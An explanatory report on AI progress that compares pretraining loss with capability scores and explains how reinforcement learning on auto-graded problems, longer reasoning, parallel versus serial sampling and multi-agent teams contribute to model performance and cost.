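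The study also underestimates how much model design contributes at large scale. Patel and Han point out that training a bigger model for longer on more chips tends to cause failures, as calculations become unstable or memory runs out. Much of the research on model design has gone into preventing these failures. They rarely occur in small models, so a test with small models cannot measure that benefit.

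### What a lower loss is worth

Kaplan compares loss with scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests of finished models. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report from oaoage, lists the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
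| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, so its extra pretraining had practical value. But o1 gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, through reinforcement learning and longer thinking. More pretraining was a poor use of a company's next few thousand chips in early 2025. The near-identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit SemiAnalysis's report that all three began as the same pretrained model.

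The comparison understates what the extra pretraining could do, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without training it to reason at length. A fairer test would compare o3 with a version of GPT-4.5 that had received the same later training. GPT-5.5 comes closer because OpenAI trained it to reason, and its pretraining loss is about the same as GPT-4.5's. Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it a "new class of intelligence", but he has an interest in promoting it. OpenAI had also improved its later training by then, so any gain may not come from pretraining alone.

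Greenblatt expected better pretraining to help most with tasks on which reinforcement learning had brought little improvement, and to make reinforcement learning itself somewhat more effective. Pachocki connects the latest gains in pretraining with results in mathematics. According to overfeed.news' account of the post, a model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking ones.

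Ivanov's analysis of open models gives a rough estimate of how much lower loss contributes to overall progress. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale for many benchmarks, while models with the same loss gained 6.9 points a year. Methods other than pretraining would therefore account for about 52% of the progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%, and better pretraining for most of the rest. The two contributions are hard to separate, because a developer with the skill and money to improve pretraining is likely to do the rest of the training well too. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

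In early 2026, Ord judged that pretraining had brought far fewer practical benefits since GPT-4 than the industry expected, and that its contribution to AI progress had roughly halved. This seems right for 2023 to 2025. But Ord considered only the effect of adding more chips, and explicitly set aside gains from more efficient pretraining. It is still unclear whether another tenfold increase in computation is worth less now than it was before GPT-4, because companies have rarely scaled up a model without also changing its data, design and later training.

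### Why pretraining recovered and clock speed did not

Clock speeds levelled off because the relation behind their growth stopped holding when current leakage kept engineers from lowering the voltage much further. In the two decades after 2003, clock speeds rose only by a percentage that had previously taken a couple of years.

The relation between computation and loss in pretraining still appears to hold. Companies fell behind the old pace because they lacked chips, could not serve larger models cheaply, and had found a more profitable use for the chips they had. These conditions can all change as data centres open or as the alternative becomes more expensive. The flat stretch in OpenAI's curve lasted about three years.

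Nesov's view has held up well. Nesov argued that the returns to computation had always been modest, and that GPT-4.5 disappointed people because they compared a tenfold increase with the hundredfold increases of earlier generations. In this view, pretraining seemed to slow in 2023 and 2024 because companies had added little of it to the models they released, and progress from pretraining would probably resume. The loss curves fit this explanation, but they fit Nesov's emphasis on new hardware less well, since Anthropic improved its released models with runs of fairly ordinary size. McCandlish's statement did not cover Anthropic's unreleased models, which may be larger.

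Ord was right that the leading companies had sharply reduced the growth of their training runs, and that the company with the most pretraining no longer automatically had the best model. He described the slump as at least temporary and possibly permanent. A permanent slump now looks unlikely for pretraining as a whole, but it is still possible for progress from adding chips, because the evidence from Anthropic suggests that its gains came mainly from research. Josh You did not expect another run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, so the large data centres now under construction have yet to provide a real test of whether adding chips still works.

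The supply of text could still produce a limit more like the one on voltage. Nobody is producing another internet's worth of text, and Patel and Han note that developers can improve a fixed collection only so far by selecting from it. Companies already add text written by AI models, but Patel and Han did not test how well this works. They see no particular reason to expect it to fail, but if it did, the largest source of gains in their experiments would run out.

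The loss also has a floor, the E in the scaling law. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki counts the floor's unknown position among the difficulties of using loss as a measure. If E for OpenAI's test code is 0.4, a model with a loss of 0.732 is still far above it. If E is 0.65, the company has already removed three quarters of the avoidable loss it had with GPT-3.5, and loss could keep falling at its 2026 rate for only about six more months.

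## How reinforcement learning and longer thinking took over

Most of the progress OpenAI's models made between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025 came from reinforcement learning (RL) on problems that a program can grade, and from the longer answers that RL taught the models to write. RL was cheap at first, but the longer answers made the models much more expensive to use.

### Learning from graded attempts

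This kind of RL needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a coding task with tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup, in which the model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems in every training step. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it computes.

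A program then gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure subtracts the average reward for that problem:

score of an attempt = its reward − average reward of all 16 attempts

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The procedure adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the correct attempts become slightly more likely and those in the wrong attempts slightly less likely, in proportion to the scores. The model then attempts other problems, and the cycle repeats. The longest run in the study had 7,400 steps.

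If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Khatri and colleagues therefore left such problems out of the calculation, and permanently dropped any problem the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining because a model with random parameters would almost never produce a correct solution by chance, so nearly all its scores would be zero. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that the game-playing program AlphaZero learned through self-play, without human examples. Language models can't yet do this, because they have far more possible moves at each step and far fewer early successes.

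### Why the answers get longer

In the basic method, the grader checks only the final answer, so a model gets no reward for length itself. Answers still get longer because attempts with more written reasoning are more often correct.

In the earlier example of adding up a bill, suppose the model writes out partial sums in 8 of its 16 attempts and gets 5 of those attempts right. In the other 8 it answers at once and gets 1 right. The average reward is 6/16, or 0.375, so a correct attempt scores +0.625 and a wrong one −0.375. The scores add up to +2 for the attempts with partial sums and −2 for those without. After this training step, the model is more likely to write out partial sums. Over many steps, it can pick up other useful habits in the same way, such as checking a result or abandoning a method that isn't working.

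Thinking for longer helps most when a right answer is easy to recognise. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the team behind OpenAI's o1 gave the example of a Sudoku puzzle. Someone with enough time could try many possibilities and would know at once when the grid was correct. Extra time helps much less with recalling a fact the model never learned.

OpenAI released the first o1 models in September 2024 but kept most of the method secret. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives an outside best guess that the company combined reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with training on some high-quality examples.

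The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, along with its model R1. It used RL to train an experimental version, R1-Zero, without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from about 16% to 71% during training, while its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Khatri and colleagues put this RL training at 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour), or 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining.

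The answers kept getting longer after that. The first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the version DeepSeek released in May 2025 used about 23,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

Developers often have to limit this growth in answer length, because very long answers make training slow and unstable. Khatri and colleagues normally allowed 12,288 tokens of thinking. When a model reached the limit, they inserted a statement that time was up, and the model had to give its answer.

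### How large the gains were

Comparing GPT-4o with o3 best isolates the effect of the new methods, because the two models have nearly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. OpenAI measured the loss, but the scores come from its competitor Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Faisal explains.

The ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic adds its own tests to the public ones in its version, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. On the public index, Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* puts that model at 128, and Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 (90% confidence interval 145.3 to 148.5). The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is therefore 19 points on the public index, similar to the 22 on Anthropic's. The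 public figures are from different dates, and Epoch AI's estimates shift a little as it adds results, so a difference of a few points means little.

Since September 2024, the best score on the public index has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without reasoning has risen by only 6. At that slower rate, the 19-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken about three years instead of eleven months.

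RL and longer thinking probably don't account for all of the improvement. OpenAI also trained o3 to search the web and run code, and ordinary improvements in later training contribute something too. Anthropic's models give a hint of how much those ordinary improvements contribute. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss, and by Faisal's account they score 130, 133 and 140. The score rose 3 points from 3.5 to 3.6, without reasoning, and another 7 points with 3.7, the only reasoning model of the three.

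The new methods may also have raised the pace of progress only once at each company. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Progress at both companies was roughly steady before and after the change. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may only reflect its adopting large-scale RL a year after OpenAI, whereas others attribute it to AI agents that help with the company's research. The timing doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its scores began rising faster, but may not have used RL on a large scale until later.

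### Separating the training from the thinking

A reasoning model has had more training than its predecessor and writes longer answers. Toby Ord tried to measure how much each change contributes by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can think for longer or shorter periods, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model.

Ord plotted the newer model's benchmark scores against the number of tokens in its answers. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line. Ord then used this line to estimate what the newer model would score with answers as short as the older model's. The difference between that score and the older model's is the gain from training alone. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

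| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the newer model's longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's.

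The method assumes that Anthropic built 3.7 Sonnet on the same pretrained model as 3.6. Ord could not confirm this in 2025, but Anthropic has since published nearly equal losses, which make it more likely. The comparison still covers only one pair of models, from the first generation of reasoning models.

The percentages show how much of the improvement a company has to pay for again with every answer, not what caused the improvement. They don't mean that the older model could have made 82% of the gain just by writing for longer. Without RL, it would mostly have been unable to use the extra tokens.

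For later models, training seems to have done more than make answers longer. When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model, trained with ten times as much computation, beat o1 at equal cost and waiting time. It also reported that o3 kept improving when allowed to think longer.

### What a hundred times more buys

OpenAI's o1 announcement contained two charts of AIME scores, one showing the effect of more RL and the other the effect of more thinking time. Each covered roughly a hundredfold increase in computation. Ord estimated the slopes:

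- A hundred times more inference-time compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%.
- A hundred times more RL raised it from about 33% to about 66%.

The first result is fairly typical. Ord found much the same climb for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of the AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. Other combinations of model and benchmark level off sooner or climb more slowly. In the typical case, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about 30 points, so going from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 helps only as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, despite adding ten times as many tokens.

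The RL line is about half as steep, so by this estimate the climb from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL. In a chart from the launch of o3, scores rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which is consistent with that estimate. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much RL. In these cases, ten times more RL helped about as much as three times more thinking.

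Companies could still scale up RL with little added computation at first, because they started with so little of it. When RL uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total for training by only 9%. Once RL uses as much computation as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further one multiplies it by almost ten. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025, Grok 4's training used as much computation for RL as for pretraining. In October 2025, Ord concluded that the other leading companies were probably close behind, and that the gains available from RL for little extra computation were nearly over.

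Ord then asked how much more RL would equal one generation of GPT, which used to mean a hundred times more pretraining. Other researchers' estimates suggest that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference-time compute. Combining this with the slopes above gives a millionfold increase in RL, which no company could afford from today's starting point. The figure is very rough because it multiplies two uncertain ratios, and the slopes come largely from a single maths competition.

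### Why RL learns slowly

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also gives a theoretical reason to expect poor returns. Even late in pretraining, when the model can already guess most of the text, each token carries about 3 bits of new information (a fair coin toss gives one bit). In RL with right-or-wrong grading, the model gets at most one bit for a whole attempt.

Twelve thousand tokens of ordinary text therefore provide about 36,000 bits of information, while a 12,000-token attempt at an AIME problem provides at most one. An attempt at a long software task may run to a million tokens and still provide no more than one bit. Attempts average a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, the average is about half a bit, because the result is easier to predict.

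Ord acknowledges that a bit about whether the model solved the task is usually more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment, and that graders can sometimes award partial credit. The success of RL since 2024 shows that a model can gain a lot from few bits. But Ord guesses that these gains are narrower than those from pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model a little about everything people have written about, while RL can greatly improve it on the kinds of task it practises. For example, DeepMind's early RL systems played individual Atari games at a superhuman level, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If Ord is right, benchmark gains from RL are weaker evidence of improvement in untested skills than gains from pretraining were.

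### How firm the estimate is

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that longer thinking is often a cheaper way to improve results than more RL, at least on tasks a model can already sometimes solve. But it doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points.

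The slope also depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, their method improved more than twice as fast with added computation as the one DeepSeek had used, though their runs were much smaller than OpenAI's. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient in 2024, when it was a tiny part of the cost, and has probably improved it since. Epoch AI adds that RL lets models complete some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of thinking. For those tasks, the gain from RL can't be converted into an equivalent amount of thinking.

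Ord's figure is therefore best taken as a measurement of one company's early methods. The finding that increasing RL helps less than increasing thinking time by the same proportion has more support, since it appeared in several comparisons and Epoch AI largely agrees.

Khatri and colleagues provide much better data, though on smaller models. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 maths problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and measured how often the model solved them. Its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

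R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computation spent on RL, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose the model starts at 20% and the curve has an exponent of 2 and a ceiling of 61%, the ceiling the study found for its best method. The success rate is only 20.4% at a tenth of C_mid, 40.5% at C_mid, and 60.6% at ten times C_mid. Unlimited further RL would add less than half a percentage point. The scaling law for pretraining flattens far more gradually.

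The ceiling is specific to the model, training method and set of problems, and developers can raise it. In one test, calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth as much RL training.

Khatri and colleagues also used the curve to forecast their largest run, correctly predicting the results at 100,000 GPU-hours from the first 50,000. That is only a doubling, however, and companies want to know what happens after a tenfold or hundredfold increase. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. The researchers found that the forecasts held when they added coding tasks, but they did not study how well the skills carry over to very different work.

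Newer studies suggest why the curve often looks straight. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the flattening usually appears only late, after more RL than most researchers can afford. Before that, a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits about as well as the curve. It predicts results reliably up to about twice the computation in maths, and less reliably in coding and planning. Ord's straight lines may be the middle of such a curve. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) adds that the returns to RL depend on both the total computation and how well the problems suit the model. A company that runs short of suitable problems can therefore reach a ceiling even if it has plenty of chips.

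### What a long answer costs

Suppose a company has spent $100 million on pretraining a model, and the model's usual 500-token answer costs half a cent. The company can improve the model's results by adding $1 million of RL. The model then learns to write 15,000 tokens, 30 times as many, and each answer costs 15 cents. Ord describes roughly these proportions for the first reasoning models, with RL at 1% of the cost of pretraining and answers 30 times as long.

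Alternatively, the company could pretrain a new model with ten times as much computation. By the estimates Ord cites, this would improve its answers about as much as thinking for 30 times as long. The training would cost another $900 million. Each short answer would also cost about one cent more, because the new model would have about three times as many parameters. The table gives the extra cost per question.

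| Questions answered | RL | Thinking 30 times as long | Ten times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1.00 | $0.145 | $900.01 |
| 100 million | $0.01 | $0.145 | $9.01 |
| 10 billion | $0.0001 | $0.145 | $0.10 |

The cost of RL per question soon becomes negligible, but the cost of thinking stays the same however many customers share the model. Beyond about 6.7 billion questions, the larger model is cheaper. But the company can reserve long answers for the questions that need them. If only one in ten does, the average extra cost falls to about 1.5 cents. The larger model makes every answer more expensive, including the easy ones, so it then pays off only after more than 200 billion questions.

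The table leaves out the fall in prices over time, which is Epoch AI's main objection to Ord. Prices fall because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and buy better chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only to about a third. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, the 15-cent answer would cost half a cent again in about one and a half to two years.

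Epoch AI gives reasons why this may not last. Small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be less reliable than their benchmark scores suggest, and a model below some size may be too small for general work however it is trained. Ord's concern applies to customers who always want the best available results, because they will keep paying for long answers from the newest model even if prices keep falling. Customers who need only what the best model could do two years ago can expect to pay much less.

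Multicore chips did not bring a comparable increase in running costs. In the idealised example from 2004, two slower cores used about as much power as one fast core and did 1.6 times as much work. Thinking for 30 times as long takes about 30 times as much computation on the same chips, and roughly 30 times the electricity. In return, the user gets a better answer to a single question, whereas a second core could not speed up a program with a single thread. Chipmakers also needed programmers to make use of the extra cores, while AI users could benefit from longer thinking by asking the same questions as before and waiting longer.

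### Better pretraining makes RL more productive

More pretraining and more RL also work better together than separately. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, because training language models at many sizes would have cost too much. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to about 52 billion tokens of human game records. They then taught the models to write out possible lines of play before moving, and trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model got a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

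Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the results fitted this formula:

R = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first try, L is its pretraining loss, C is the computation spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term means a model with a lower loss does better after the same amount of RL. The second term means each tenfold increase in C adds g to the success rate. g was larger for models pretrained on more tokens, and model size had a smaller effect on g.

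Suppose a lightly pretrained model solves 20% of the puzzles and gains 5 percentage points from each tenfold increase in RL, while a better pretrained one solves 30% and gains 8. After a hundredfold increase, they solve 30% and 46%, so the advantage from better pretraining has grown from 10 points to 16.

For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the budget for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, starting RL early was a waste because the model was still too weak to learn much from it.

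RL mostly made the models better on their first try. When Shen and colleagues gave the larger models 16 tries at each puzzle, RL hardly changed how often at least one was right, and sometimes lowered it slightly. More pretraining often helped more than RL did. Researchers dispute whether RL teaches new skills or only makes a model use existing ones more reliably. In the chess models, it did some of both. On easy puzzles, it mainly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also raised the probability of wrong ones.

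Chess is far simpler than language, and these models were tiny by industry standards. The formula also holds only while a model is still improving steadily. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary text, using a single model of 1 billion parameters that they trained on mathematics and tested at 14 stages of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model needs only a sixth as much RL, which is consistent with this pattern, but nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of GPT-5.

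The relation between clock speed and cores helped chipmakers less, because both drew on the same limited power. Pretraining and RL also compete for a company's money and chips, but the company can pretrain a model once and then run several rounds of RL on it. Its budget can also grow from year to year, unlike the heat limit of a desktop chip. If the relation between pretraining and RL holds for large models, the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 should also have made its RL more productive.

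## Where serial steps limit AI reasoning and teams of agents

The switch to multicore chips moved computing from serial speed towards parallel work. Reasoning models have partly reversed this. They run on chips with thousands of cores, but much of their improvement comes from long chains of reasoning in which each token can be generated only after the one before it. Extra chips let a company answer more questions at once but do little to speed up a single long chain.

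### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers that each process every token of a text at the same time. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token from the real tokens before it rather than from its own earlier predictions, so it can make all the predictions in parallel. A transformer with 100 layers can train on every token of a 1,000-token passage in about 100 consecutive steps, one per layer.

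When the same model writes 1,000 tokens, each token becomes part of the input for the next. The model must therefore run through all 100 layers 1,000 times, which takes 100,000 consecutive steps. The arithmetic per token is similar, but far less of it can happen at once.

Recurrent networks, an older type of language model, processed text one token at a time even in training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) names this as a central reason they were hard to scale, because they could not use parallel chips efficiently. Transformers removed the need to process tokens in order during training, which made training efficient but left the model with a fixed number of steps for each token it writes. Written reasoning adds steps, because the model can write as many intermediate results as a problem needs and read them back.

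Reinforcement learning brings this serial work into training, because the model has to generate each attempt token by token. More chips allow more attempts at once, but they don't make any one attempt much faster.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, argues that adding parallel computation is not enough for many important problems, and that progress on them requires more serial steps. The paper opens with the example of Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of steps. A hundred easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

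The paper makes this precise with classes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the work grows with input length. In every row of the table, total hardware or time may grow no faster than a fixed power of that length.

| Class | Consecutive steps needed as the input gets longer |
|---|---|
| TC⁰ | A fixed number |
| TC | A power of the logarithm of the length |
| P | Up to a power of the length itself |

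Adding up a million numbers one at a time takes 999,999 consecutive steps. Enough processors working together can do it in 20 rounds, because they can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Addition is therefore a parallel problem, even though a language model that writes out partial sums does it serially. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it belongs to the complexity class TC, and inherently serial if it does not.

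One of the paper's examples of an inherently serial problem is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules determine each cell in the next row from the three nearest cells above it. Nobody knows a general way to compute a distant row without working through the rows in between. The paper's other examples include predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making a series of decisions that each affect the next, and answering mathematical questions.

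The argument depends on P-complete problems, such as finding the output of a network of logic gates from its inputs. Any problem in P can be efficiently translated into this one, so a fast parallel method for solving it would give one for every problem in P. Rule 110 and the motion of colliding balls can both simulate such a network. The argument is looser for mathematical questions, because a school maths problem also forms a network of calculations but usually one with only a few steps.

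A single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, because the number of layers is fixed. It therefore can't solve an inherently serial problem for inputs of every size. Recurrent networks can, and so can transformers that repeat their layers or write out their reasoning.

Liu and colleagues describe the failure of single-pass models as provable, but the proof assumes that some problems in P lie outside TC. Most theorists believe this, but nobody appears to have proved it as of early December 2026. AI systems settled many other old questions in the field that autumn. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems on one day in October, although none brought P versus NP, the field's most famous question, closer to an answer.

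Widespread belief is also weaker evidence than it was a year ago, because in October AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another assumption that much of the field had relied on. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) says this lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. If TC and P are equal, parallel hardware could in principle replace any of these long chains, though perhaps only in impractical quantities.

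Even if the assumption is true, it applies to the hardest cases of each problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases people meet in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. As experimental support for their argument, they cite a test with a simulated walking humanoid, in which a network with eight layers did better than one with four layers that were each 16 times as wide.

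Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. The steps run one after another, but Liu and colleagues prove that if the model's network is in TC⁰, the model can't solve anything outside TC⁰, even with infinitely many steps. They start from an earlier result that the error shrinks in proportion to d/T, where T is the number of steps and d is roughly the number of ways in which the output can vary. If d stays the same, a fixed number of steps gets close enough to the answer however long the input is, and repeating a fixed-depth network a fixed number of times still gives a fixed depth.

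This agrees with what researchers see in practice. For example, one diffusion model for text had similar perplexity with 32 and 1,024 steps. The theorem doesn't cover outputs for which d grows with the problem, so it might not apply to a diffusion model that writes out long reasoning.

### Many attempts at one question

A company can use parallel chips on a single question by having the model try it many times. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

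1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 10%, ten attempts have a 65% chance of including a right answer, 22 have a 90% chance, and 50 have a 99.5% chance.

Repeated attempts become a poor substitute for a chain of reasoning when a task has many dependent steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If it can check only the final result, about one attempt in a million succeeds, and it needs more than 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success. If it can check each step before going on, it needs about two tries per step, or about 40 in all.

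The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is right, but someone still has to find the right one. This is easy in mathematics when the model writes its proofs for Lean, a program that checks them automatically. A company can then run thousands of attempts and keep one that passes. Aaronson notes that AI companies now routinely publish Lean versions with their proofs. Tests can check computer programs in a similar way, though a program can pass them and still be wrong.

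Without such a check, a common method is to choose the most frequent answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 30%. Ten attempts have a 97% chance of including the right answer. But as the number of attempts grows, the most frequent answer becomes almost certain to be that particular wrong answer.

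A model can sometimes do better than a majority vote by reading the attempts and judging them. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters wrote 16 attempts at each of 10,000 questions. A further round of reasoning over the attempts consistently beat the vote, and often found the right answer even when fewer than half the attempts had it.

Attempts by the same model are not fully independent either, since they share its misconceptions. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) examines this with a simplified mathematical model. In its example, one attempt fails 16% of the time, and thinking for longer can reduce this to 8% at best. If the attempts were independent, a vote among enough of them would almost never fail. But if all the attempts succeed or fail together in a fifth of cases, the vote fails about 3% of the time, which is better than longer thinking. If they do so in four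 fifths of cases, the vote fails about 13% of the time, and longer thinking is better. The two methods fail equally often when the attempts succeed or fail together in about half of cases.

### Parallel and sequential thinking at equal cost

Experiments comparing the two approaches have produced opposite results. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters had between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens for each question in GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science. Repeatedly refining one answer beat a vote over separate answers by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at every token budget. Liu and colleagues cite similar results, in which longer chains beat voting with the same number of tokens on four mathematics benchmarks.

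Voting did especially badly on tasks that mainly require a model to carry out many steps without a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared written reasoning with voting over many quick answers on such tasks, using Google's Gemma 3 and about the same number of tokens for each method. Voting helped slightly, but far less than written reasoning.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters did better with parallel attempts than with a single attempt that the researchers kept extending by telling the model to wait and think more. With 16,000 tokens per question, the parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate.

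*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) also found that models did better on competition mathematics and programming when they produced separate solutions in parallel than when they saw their earlier work and tried again. The parallel approach still did better when the researchers gave both approaches a perfect way to choose their best solution.

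The main reason appears to be that the models stopped exploring. When they could see all their earlier solutions, they spent far fewer tokens on thinking and often repeated themselves. On one problem whose answer was 735, a model gave 147 in its seventh solution, then gave it again in its eighth with nearly the same reasoning. Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions, not equal numbers of tokens, so the serial approach used less computation. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against asking a model to try again than against long reasoning.

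Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how much reasoning the models had already done. *The Sequential Edge* and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* began with models that normally answer without long reasoning, so they had much to gain from extra serial steps. The studies that favour parallel attempts used reasoning models that had already reasoned until they stopped on their own. For those models, starting a new attempt helped more than extending the old one.

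One long chain also takes more computation than several short chains with the same total number of tokens. Each new token in a transformer draws on all the tokens before it, so part of the computation grows with the square of the chain's length. One chain of 16,000 tokens involves about 128 million comparisons between tokens, while 16 chains of 1,000 tokens involve 8 million in total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that parallel attempts can therefore use more tokens for the same computation. Evaluations that give both methods the same number of tokens somewhat favor long chains.

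Parallel attempts can save time too. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) tested a very small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly improving its answer. With the same amount of computation, 100 parallel runs took 0.18 seconds and one long run took 8.0 seconds. The parallel runs were also about 11 points more accurate. The time advantage disappeared when the chip worked on 1,024 puzzles at once, because the long runs could then use its full capacity as well. A company with many users waiting can fill its chips in much the same way.

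### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that works in steps, such as searching the web or running a program, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. Several agents can divide a task, as cores divide a program. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when this helps in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their results without checking them. Centralised teams had a coordinator who assigned work and combined the results, decentralised teams discussed the task among themselves, and hybrid teams did some of both. Testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five designs on four kinds of task made 180 configurations. Each team had the same total number of steps as the single agent, so each member had fewer.

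| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's official filings while another looked at news and a third examined its operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough.

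The Minecraft tasks involved little work that agents could divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though both pieces of information were immediately available. Only the agent that made the wall did necessary work, and messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

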